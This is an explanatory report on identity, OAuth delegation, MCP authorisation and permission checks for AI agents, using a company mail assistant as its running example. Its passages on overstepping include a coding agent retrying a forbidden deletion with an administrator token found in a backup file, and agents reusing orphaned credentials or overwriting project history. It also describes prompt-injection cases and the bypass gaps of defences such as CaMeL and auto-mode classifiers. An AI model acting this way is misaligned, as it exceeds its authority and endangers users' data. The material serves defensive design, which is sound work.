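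The opposing case is strongest where an agent deals with another organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, points out that SPIRE has to know and control the infrastructure before it can verify a program's identity. The company can meet that condition for its own mail assistant, but it cannot inspect the machines that run a supplier's agent, so it has to trust the supplier's checks. The paper therefore calls for agent identities that are portable between organisations and compatible with OAuth's delegated access. Separate systems can be a problem even within one government. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports the intelligence official Doug Cossa's statement that US agencies have no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents.

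Decentralised identifiers, which are names that do not depend on a single platform's identity provider, are one proposed way to identify agents. The holder typically proves control of one with a cryptographic key. A commenter writing as astral100 (2026) asked NIST to add them to the project, along with the AT Protocol, which underlies the social network Bluesky, as a working example of agent identity on open networks.

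Such an identifier would show the company that the supplier's agent writing today holds the same key as the one it dealt with last week, but not that the agent is authorised to sign contracts for the supplier. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes this point and adds that decentralised identifiers do not ensure that an agent has not been modified since it received its credentials. The company still needs someone it has reason to trust to vouch for the agent's authority.

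Readers of NIST's August post raised two further objections. A commenter from Hushmesh, which is developing an alternative, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including those of its operators and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, anyone relying on them has to trust every organisation involved. This difficulty is real, but new identifiers would not remove it unless the parties could also verify what lies behind them.

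Another commenter wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. That is correct, and a new kind of identity would have the same limitation. Even a correctly identified mail assistant can send the wrong attachment to the intended recipient. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) separates identity from other functions, such as representing the agent's task, gathering evidence for a decision and applying policy.

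Existing standards seem sufficient to identify an agent that works inside one company. The case for a new standard is stronger for agents with no prior relationship, which NIST has left for later. The design of such a standard is not yet settled. Flanagan lists two independent proposals, both called AAuth. One extends OAuth, and the other is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

### Registering and removing agents

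Even the safest arrangement fails if nobody knows which agents exist. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends treating agents as distinct identities with their own lifecycle and extending existing identity systems to manage them. A company can keep its registry of agents in an ordinary database. The mail assistant's entry should list its name, owner, purpose, component versions, permissions and expiry date, as well as the employee it serves. The company can enforce registration by issuing credentials only to registered agents.

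Agents on employees' laptops are the most likely to be missing from a company's registry. NIST notes that local deployments make a central registry difficult and encourage people to store static credentials in files. An agent that uses the employee's own login never has to request a credential, which is when the registry would record it. The company can search for such agents, but it will probably find more of them if the registered version is also easier to set up. NIST similarly wants the secure path in consumer products to be the easy one.

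The registration should expire as well as the credential. SPIRE will renew a ten-minute credential indefinitely while the registration remains, so a forgotten assistant could keep its access for years. If the registration lasts 90 days, the owner has to confirm four times a year that the assistant is still in use and still needs its permissions. If the owner has left the company, nobody confirms, and the assistant stops. An agent that runs something essential needs a deputy owner and a warning before the registration expires, because it could otherwise stop without notice.

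**Removal.** Deleting the assistant's registration prevents new credentials from being issued, but the existing one works until it expires. In an urgent shutdown, the mail server must therefore also block the assistant's name and close any open connections. The administrator then has to withdraw the employee's delegations and delete any API keys the assistant held for other services. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, which are still valid although nobody is responsible for them, and use them to gain more access. For example, a different agent could find the removed assistant's old key in a file.

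**Exposed credentials.** If a key turns up in a log or a shared file, the owner should revoke it first and investigate afterwards. The investigation is much easier when each assistant has its own key, because the owner can compare that assistant's saved tool calls with the mail server's log. Requests that appear only in the server's log may have come from a thief. If 500 assistants share a key, the investigator needs complete records from all of them, and revoking the key stops them all until the company issues replacements.

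## How authority passes from a person to an agent and onward

Even with its own identity, the mail assistant needs permission to read anyone's mail. It usually gets this through an OAuth grant, in which a person lets a program use part of their access without giving it their password.

### An OAuth grant step by step

Suppose an employee, Alice, connects the assistant to her mail account. The authorisation server issues credentials, and the mail server accepts them.

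1. The harness opens Alice's browser at the authorisation server. Its request names the assistant, the mail server and the permissions it wants, and includes a hash of a secret the harness has just generated.
2. Alice signs in and sees a consent screen that lists the permissions. She approves them.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the harness with a short-lived code.
4. The harness sends the code and the secret to the authorisation server. Anyone who had intercepted the code would not have the secret.
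5. The authorisation server returns an access token, a credential unrelated to the tokens a model reads. It has a scope (what it permits), an audience (the service it is for) and an expiry time.
6. The harness attaches the access token to every request. The mail server checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, that it names the mail server as its audience, and that its scope covers the operation.

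The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the harness get new access tokens without asking Alice again.

### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the internet standard for exchanging one token for another. It distinguishes two ways a program can act for a person. In impersonation, the receiving service cannot tell the program from the person. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token typically names both the program and the person.

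A delegation token for the mail assistant could contain these fields, with simplified names and times:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" },
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send.internal",
  "exp": "09:10"
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the company's authorisation server. Alice is the subject (`sub`), whose authority the token carries, and the mail assistant is the actor (`act`), which uses the token. Without the `act` line, this would be an impersonation token. An impersonation token could have the same scope and lifetime, so it would not necessarily give the assistant more access, but the mail server's log would name only Alice.

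To get a delegation token, the harness sends the authorisation server two tokens, one representing Alice and one representing the assistant. If it sends only Alice's, delegation is impossible. Even with both, the server decides whether to issue a token that names both Alice and the assistant, so a developer should check what the server returns.

Alice's own token can also contain a `may_act` field that names the programs allowed to act for her. The authorisation server should authenticate whoever requests an exchange, because otherwise a thief could use one stolen token to obtain others.

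### Adding a sub-agent

Suppose the assistant passes long email threads to a summariser, a separate agent with its own identity. The assistant's harness first exchanges its token for one that the summariser can use:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summariser",
    "act": { "sub": "mail-assistant" }
  },
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "exp": "09:06"
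}
```

The outermost actor in the token is the current one, and earlier actors are nested inside it. RFC 8693 requires the mail server to base its decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, so the nested entry for the mail assistant is informational. If earlier actors' permissions counted, the summariser could send mail simply because the assistant can, and each handover could add authority.

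The rule also prevents the mail server from refusing a token because an earlier actor is untrusted, so the authorisation server has to check for untrusted actors when it issues the token.

The nested record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because RFC 8693 does not require each agent to sign its own step. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating a delegation path over several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe actors, including agents, in different kinds of token. Both are individual proposals, and *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no token format with a verifiable delegation chain was in wide use. An investigator can rely on the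 nested record if one trusted authorisation server made every exchange, but less so when the chain crosses several companies.

### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is what it may do for a particular person on a particular task:

effective authority = person's rights ∩ agent's grant ∩ task's scope

The symbol ∩ means an operation must be in all three sets. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, including mail in the finance team's shared mailbox, and send the summary to that team.

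| Operation | Alice's rights | Assistant's grant | Task's scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Alice's mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Send mail inside the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Delete Alice's mail | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Send mail outside the company | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Read the finance team's mailbox | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The effective authority consists of the first two operations. The last row shows why the mail server has to look up Alice's current rights as well as check the token. The scope `mail.read` covers reading mail in general, but Alice has no access to the finance mailbox. Her rights may also have changed since the authorisation server issued the token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks on the server as a common mistake.

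For the summariser, the formula includes a fourth set, the summariser's own grant. If that grant covers only reading mail, the result contains only reading Alice's mail. Each further agent adds another set, which can shrink the result but never enlarge it.

The task's scope is the hardest of these sets to write down. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task scoping, which limits what an agent does, from resource scoping, which limits the data and tools it can use. South, Marro and colleagues recommend building on resource scoping, because a program can list resources and enforce the limits exactly, while plain language is too ambiguous to enforce by itself.

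In one design, an LLM turns the person's instruction into formal rules, which the person then reviews. Alice might write "use this morning's mail, but leave out anything from HR" and get back a rule with a time range and a list of excluded senders. She could overlook a mistake in the rule. But if the LLM writes the rule before the assistant reads any mail, a stranger's email cannot influence it.

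The formula also leaves out who will read the output, so delegation does not stop a finance assistant from revealing salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reports that no standard method exists for limiting an agent in a group chat to what all members of the group may see. Including every reader's permissions in the intersection would be safe, but it would stop the assistant from sending the finance team any summary of Alice's mail, since nobody on the team can open her mailbox. Alice or a company policy therefore has to specify what the assistant may share.

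### How authority grows by mistake

The easiest way to give the summariser access is to pass it a copy of the assistant's token. The summariser can then send mail inside the company, although it only needs to read it. If an email contains an injected instruction to message a colleague and the summariser follows it, the mail server will accept the request and record the mail assistant as the actor. With a read-only token, the server would refuse the request.

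A request for one token that works at several services can have a similar effect. According to Jones and colleagues, such a request covers every listed scope at every listed service. If the assistant needs to read files and write calendar entries, a single token with the scopes "read" and "write" for both services would also let it change files and read the calendar. Using two tokens, each with one scope for one service, avoids this.

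Audience restriction also limits the damage if someone takes over a service. An attacker who controls the calendar server could collect the tokens it receives, but the mail server would reject them because they were issued for a different audience. Audience restriction does not help when a sub-agent misuses a token at the intended service, as in the summariser example, so a token needs a narrow scope as well as a single audience.

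Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server at every handover. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes two alternative token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, which let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. These suit networks of agents with no central server, but are harder to cancel later. For a mail assistant and a summariser in one company, token exchange is probably better, because the delay is small and the server gives the company a central place to apply its policy.

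### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The rules in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version dated 28 July, apply only to servers that agents reach over HTTP. Servers that run as local programs and communicate through standard input and output take credentials from their environment instead.

If the assistant contacts a protected MCP server without an access token, the server refuses the request and indicates where to find its authorisation server. The MCP server should also list the scopes the assistant needs. The rest of the process follows the six steps above. The harness must name the MCP server in its authorisation and token requests, and the MCP server must reject tokens issued for any other server.

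According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July version also requires the harness to verify the issuer's name when an authorisation server's reply includes one. Without this check, an attacker who runs one authorisation server could try to get the harness to send that server a code issued by another.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server from passing the token it receives from an assistant on to another service. For example, an MCP server for mail may be little more than a layer in front of a provider's mail service. Forwarding the assistant's token would be the simplest design, but the MCP server must use a separate token from the mail service's own authorisation server.

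*Security Best Practices* justifies the ban by warning that the mail service might treat a forwarded token as already validated by the MCP server, and that the service's logs could attribute the request to the wrong program. A thief could also steal data through an MCP server that forwards tokens unchecked. The ban doesn't specify how the MCP server should get the second token. In 2025 *Identity Management for Agentic AI* reported that developers often built their own solutions for this step. Token exchange is one option if the mail service's authorisation server supports it.

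MCP lets an agent start with few permissions and request more as it needs them, so its scopes can accumulate. If the assistant tries to send mail with a read-only token, the server should refuse and list the missing scope, and the harness can then ask for a new token. The specification recommends requesting the earlier scopes together with the new one, so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. But an assistant that sends one email in January could then still have permission to send in June. The company could prevent this by starting each task with a fresh, minimal request.

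The initial request can also be too broad. If the server does not specify which scopes the assistant needs, the harness should request every scope the server lists as supported. That list is supposed to contain only basic scopes, so if the server's developer lists every scope, each new agent may get full access.

### Enterprise grants

If 500 employees each connect their assistants to eight MCP servers, they must complete 4,000 separate authorisations. Enterprise grants let an administrator decide once for everyone.

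*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how this works. Alice signs in through her company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins. The harness exchanges proof of her login for a signed grant addressed to the other application's authorisation server. That server already trusts the identity provider, so it can issue an access token without asking Alice to approve anything. It still applies its own policy and can refuse or limit access.

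The IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the proposal as a draft, but it is not yet a standard. Version 04, from 21 May 2026, was due to expire on 22 November unless a newer version replaced it. The proposal builds on *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026), a more general draft about carrying identity and authority between organisations, which had reached version 14 by June.

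Products already use the enterprise grant. The Model Context Protocol project has declared its Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension stable, with Okta as the first supported identity provider. Claude, Claude Code and Visual Studio Code support the extension, as do servers from Asana, Atlassian and Figma. The IETF draft could still change, so early adopters may have to update their software.

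According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the identity provider can adjust access to MCP servers as employees join, change roles or leave. But the extension controls only which servers an agent can connect to. The technology writer Ehsan Hosseini argues that sensitive actions still need their own policy checks (reported in InfoQ, 2026). For example, the identity provider can let Alice's assistant connect to the mail server without assessing the emails the assistant sends.

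### Broad scopes and unread consent screens

A scope is a label, and the service that accepts it defines what it means. If the mail server offers only `mail.send`, no token can limit the assistant to internal addresses, so the company needs a separate check on recipients. The draft by Parecki and colleagues also supports structured authorisation details, which could restrict recipients to a list of permitted domains if the mail server could enforce the list.

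Agents that operate a webmail page through the user's browser can bypass scopes. They use the user's logged-in session, so the mail server cannot easily tell their clicks from the user's.

Consent screens are a weak safeguard if people approve requests without reading them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of operations within seconds, far more than anyone could review. South and colleagues also warn of "prompt fatigue". Neither paper measures how often people approve agents' requests unread, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

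Both papers recommend policies for routine actions and approval prompts for unusual ones. This reduces the number of prompts, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as routine. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* acknowledges that authorising a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege.

Sometimes the consent screen does not appear. An MCP server that connects many programs to an outside service may use one client name for all of them. After Alice approves that name once, the outside service may skip the screen when a malicious program connects through the same server. MCP therefore requires such a server to ask for Alice's consent to each program before forwarding that program's request.

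### Revocation and absent users

Withdrawing a grant or deleting a registration does not cancel credentials already issued. If Alice withdraws the assistant's access at 09:05, a mail server that checks tokens without contacting the issuer will accept the assistant's current token until it expires at 09:10. At one email per second, the assistant could send 300 emails in those five minutes.

Tokens that the assistant has already obtained by exchange may last even longer. Under RFC 8693, cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the new one. If the summariser had received a one-hour token at 09:04, it could keep reading Alice's mail until 10:04. The authorisation server can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the original. It should also check that Alice's grant is still in force before each exchange.

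The mail server could instead check every token with the authorisation server. Withdrawal would then take effect almost immediately, but each request would take longer and mail would depend on the authorisation server being available. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes a compromise, the Shared Signals Framework, through which services notify one another of security events such as a withdrawn grant. It also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, so that a token for three emails could not be used to send more than three, even if the withdrawal arrived late.

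An OAuth refresh token lets the harness keep working after Alice has logged off. But if the assistant then needs a new permission, Alice has to approve it. Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, can send the request to her phone, and the assistant can do other work until she replies.

If Alice leaves the company, she should have no rights there, and any agent acting for her should have no effective authority. But the agent could keep using her old access unless the mail server checks her current rights or the company cancels her grants, including the refresh tokens.

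Stopping an agent when its user leaves can also cause problems. An agent that spends weeks setting up equipment and accounts for new employees should not fail because the manager who started it has resigned. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends giving such agents a lasting identity separate from that of the person who started the work. The company then has to give that identity its own rights and an owner. An attacker who took over the identity could reach several systems for weeks, so these agents need tighter limits than an assistant that stops when its user leaves.

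### What a valid token cannot show

A token check, like an identity check, cannot establish whether Alice wanted an action. If a stranger's email leads the mail assistant to send a confidential summary to the wrong colleague, the token still has the right audience, expiry and scope, so the mail server accepts the request.

Signed records of what the person asked for could narrow this gap. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which one signed record contains the buyer's instruction and a second contains the specific purchase. If the buyer approves the second record, the seller has evidence that the buyer wanted that purchase. But for tasks authorised in advance, the agent can produce the second record itself when the purchase meets the stated conditions. The seller then knows only that the purchase met those conditions.

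The mail assistant could similarly have Alice sign the recipient and text of each sensitive email, which would give strong evidence of her intent if she read them first. Signing every email would remove most of the benefit of having an assistant, so the company has to decide which actions need her approval and which a program can check.

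## Deciding which actions an agent may take

A policy check can stop an email that a valid token would allow. It is ordinary code that runs after the harness has parsed a tool call and before it carries the call out. It returns one of three answers: allow, refuse or ask a person. The mail assistant's rule takes only a few lines:

```
def check_send(message):
    recipients = message.to + message.cc + message.bcc
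    for address in expand_lists(recipients):
        if domain(address) not in COMPANY_DOMAINS:
            return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

The function uses only the recipients and the company's list of domains, so its result is the same whatever text has been dropped from the model's context or added to it.

Small mistakes can still defeat a check on an email's recipients. The check has to include copied and blind-copied recipients and expand mailing lists, because the "finance" list may contain an outside accountant. It must compare each address's whole domain with the company's, since an outsider can register a domain that contains the company's name. If the directory of mailing lists is unavailable, the harness should refuse to send the email.

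### What the check should guarantee

A permission system needs to be secure and complete. It is secure if an attacker with a stated set of abilities cannot cause a forbidden effect, and complete if the agent can still do its permitted work when there is no attacker. A check that refused every email would be secure but not complete.

For the mail rule, the security claim could be that the assistant sends no email to an address outside the company's domains, whatever text an attacker gets into the context. This is true if every way of sending mail goes through the check, only an administrator can change the list of domains, and the server delivers to exactly the addresses that the check examined. None of these conditions depends on the model, so a developer can test them separately. The claim doesn't cover an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account.

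A permission system works only for effects that a program can recognise. No program can decide in general whether a summary is useful, so designers should not promise that a permission system will ensure this.

The first condition is easy to break, because an assistant with a shell or a browser may be able to send mail another way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits, in this case at the mail server. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried seven times to use a forbidden deletion function. A gate in front of the function blocked every attempt, whichever credential the agent used, including an administrator's token from a backup file.

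### Limits by tool, argument, amount, time and source

| Limit on | Example for the mail assistant | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | No tool for deleting mail | All deletions through the assistant's tools | Misuse of the sending tool |
| Argument | Recipients inside the company only | Mail to outsiders | Confidential text sent to the wrong colleague |
| Amount | At most 20 emails an hour | Mass mailing | One damaging email |
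| Time | Sending only within 30 minutes of a request | Activity long after the employee has left | Damage within the 30 minutes |
| Data source | No sending of text that comes from HR's mailbox | Leaks of that text, even to permitted recipients | Leaks of text whose origin the harness failed to track |

The harness can check the first two limits using only the current call. For limits on amount and time, it has to keep its own records, because compacting the history could make the model's count wrong. A limit of $100 per purchase allows ten purchases of $99, so the company also needs a limit on the total, which the harness checks by adding up amounts across calls.

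Restricting where an agent can send data does not control what it sends there. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service and was given an injected instruction to include a secret. A strict sandbox prevented all harm in their two main experiments, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one and 12 of 24 in the other. When the researchers let a program outside the sandbox deliver approved requests, both the reports and the secrets got through.

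The next check refused any upload that contained a complete line from the secret file. All the harmless runs succeeded, but two attacks got past the check by sending the secret's value without the rest of its line. In a small follow-up, a check that accepted only the exact approved text stopped both attacks, but it also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting. It accepted those reports once it was changed to ignore the formatting differences. These are small tests of one model, but they show why the domain check alone won't keep a confidential file from the wrong colleague.

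An action can also stay within every limit without being part of the task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

When several rules apply, their order matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends first applying the rules that refuse actions, then the rules that allow low-risk ones, and sending any remaining actions to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

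### Filtering documents before they enter the context

Many assistants search a company's documents and add the best matches to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose Alice asks what the company has decided about next year's pay, and the search covers HR files that the file server doesn't let her open. Once a passage from one of those files is in the context as a sequence of tokens, no access control applies to it. Instructing the model not to reveal the passage would rely on the model to enforce a rule that should have no exceptions. Even an answer that doesn't quote the passage may reflect what it says.

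The harness therefore has to filter documents by the requester's rights before the model receives them:

1. The search index stores, with each passage, the groups that may open the original document.
2. The harness passes Alice's identity from her login to the search system. It does not accept a name that the model has written into the tool call.
3. The system searches only the passages that Alice's groups may open.
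4. The file server confirms her current rights to the few passages selected, because the index may be out of date.

Filtering only after the search would be less useful. If four of the five best matches were HR files, Alice would get one passage, even if the company had other relevant documents she could read.

Text that the assistant derives from a document needs the same protection as the document. A summary of an HR file has no access list unless the harness gives it one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a system that labels data as secret or untrusted and gives each conversation the combined labels of everything sent into it. One HR passage would then restrict everything the model writes afterwards in that conversation. Keeping the passage out is simpler than working out later which sentences it influenced.

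This filter stops Alice from using the assistant to learn things she isn't entitled to read. It doesn't block a stranger's email to her, or any hostile instructions in it, because she is entitled to read that email.

### CaMeL

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models to limit what hostile text can do. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this idea. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before anything reads the mail. For Alice's request to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to the finance team, the program might be:

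```
emails  = get_emails(since="this morning")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_email(to="finance-team", body=summary)
```

Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward all correspondence, the quarantined model may follow that instruction and write nonsense into the summary, but it cannot add a second `send_email` line because the program is already complete.

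Dividing the models protects the plan but not the values that the plan uses. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to send the minutes to the address in Bob's latest email. The program has to read the address from that email, so an attacker who can alter it can redirect the minutes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient to explain CaMeL's second layer, in which the interpreter tags every value with its origin and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the interpreter carries these tags along as the program runs and checks them against a policy before each tool call. A policy could refuse any email whose recipient isn't allowed to read all the sources of its text.

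Researchers usually test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems. According to Singh and Srinivasa, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Garby and colleagues report that two injections still counted as successful in the original evaluation. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's payment instructions, which is outside CaMeL's threat model. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

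Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found a much larger drop in completed tasks. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 67% or 71% of the tasks without attacks, depending on the model. With the policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model. The banking set has only 16 tasks, so the margin of error is about 27 percentage points, and the result does not estimate CaMeL's performance in general. Another group also found a low completion rate, with CaMeL completing 7 of 21 messaging tasks when policies were on. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also reports a trade-off in its own design. Up to 42% of simulated injections succeeded without policies and none succeeded with them, but the policies ruled out some legitimate work.

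Some attacks can be stopped without the policies. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed an action that a plan for the task would not normally contain. Fixing the plan in advance usually stops those attacks. The exception was a task that told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. For that task, CaMeL's model sometimes wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so without policies an attacker could choose which tool the agent used.

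The interpreter's tracking also has gaps. For example, a program might change a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL updates the variable's tag only when the value changes, so if the balance is high, the variable still counts as public even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

### Designs that build on CaMeL

Garby and colleagues' LLMbda is probably the most important successor of 2026, because it addresses both the gaps in tracking and the lost tasks. It is a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. The researchers proved that, with a few stated exceptions, changing only the untrusted inputs cannot change what the protected parts of a program receive. The proof covers the software that runs the agent and was checked with the proof assistant Lean.

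One exception is the endorse command, which marks a particular untrusted value as acceptable. The model can include this command in its plan before reading any untrusted data, and a reviewer can find each use. The agent also tests its plan on made-up data until it works. CaMeL instead corrects errors while handling real data, and the repeated attempts can leak information.

With GPT-5.2, the LLMbda agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both successes came from a task in which the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, which the attacker had replaced. Removing the endorse command blocks this attack but also reduces the share of tasks completed, from 75% to 62.5% with one model. If the user has told the agent to do what a document says, labels cannot distinguish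 a genuine document from a forged one with the same origin.

A different problem appears when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read job applications from a database, a second summarised them, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, and the second agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

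Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects instructions that contain tool output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a second benchmark, protecting each agent separately lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. The researchers ran these tests without policies on data, so the figures exclude the drawback of such policies that Garby and colleagues measured. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, which suggests that AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to distinguish the best systems.

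These results may not apply to agents that work mainly through a command line. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two defences to such agents: Progent, which checks each tool's name and arguments against formal rules, and a simplified version of CaMeL. Nine of ten comparisons showed no clear reduction in successful attacks, and Progent cut the share of completed tasks by 64 to 75% on three of the four models measured. In Progent's own evaluation on AgentDojo, which Singh and Srinivasa cite, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while task completion fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. One likely reason is that a single shell command can do almost anything, so rules about a tool's name and arguments are much less able to separate safe actions from harmful ones. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own adaptations.

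### The Rule of Two

A company can apply a much simpler restriction without a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

This resembles Willison's earlier test of the mail assistant, but the third property also covers changes such as deleting a file. An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision.

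Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could meet the rule in three ways. It could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The domain check is a version of the third option that treats everyone in the company as a trusted recipient. It meets the rule less well if the assistant can also delete mail or edit shared files, because a stranger's email could still cause damage inside the company.

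The rule is easy to apply when designing an agent, but it classifies data only as private or not, with no degrees of sensitivity. It also doesn't address the agent's own mistakes. Meta warns that a design can meet the rule and still fail if the person supervising the agent approves a warning without reading it.

### What people approve

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they accepted about 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. These rates alone do not prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to review some requests more closely.

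In a more direct test, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Even so, permission prompts are a weak safeguard if users refuse only about one clearly dangerous command in seven.

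Approval prompts often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

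The missing information may also come from several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report". The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look right.

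The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny such requests, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
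| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The last two screens contained the same information, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The mail assistant's prompt should therefore show the employee's original restriction, the actual recipients and the sources of any attachment. The approval should cover only that exact email, so the harness requests approval again if anything changes.

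Better approval prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 20 approvals a day would take 11 minutes. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

### Automated approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

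In the design described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow harmless operations, such as reading files. A classifier judges other actions using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

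Anthropic reports that auto mode's classifier catches about 83% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorised. This figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 91%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

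In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Obviously dangerous commands are easier to judge than overeager ones, so this is not evidence that auto mode had improved on 83%. Adding the human reviewers would have made little difference. They refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that they approved. Using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 of the 1,053 commands would still have got through.

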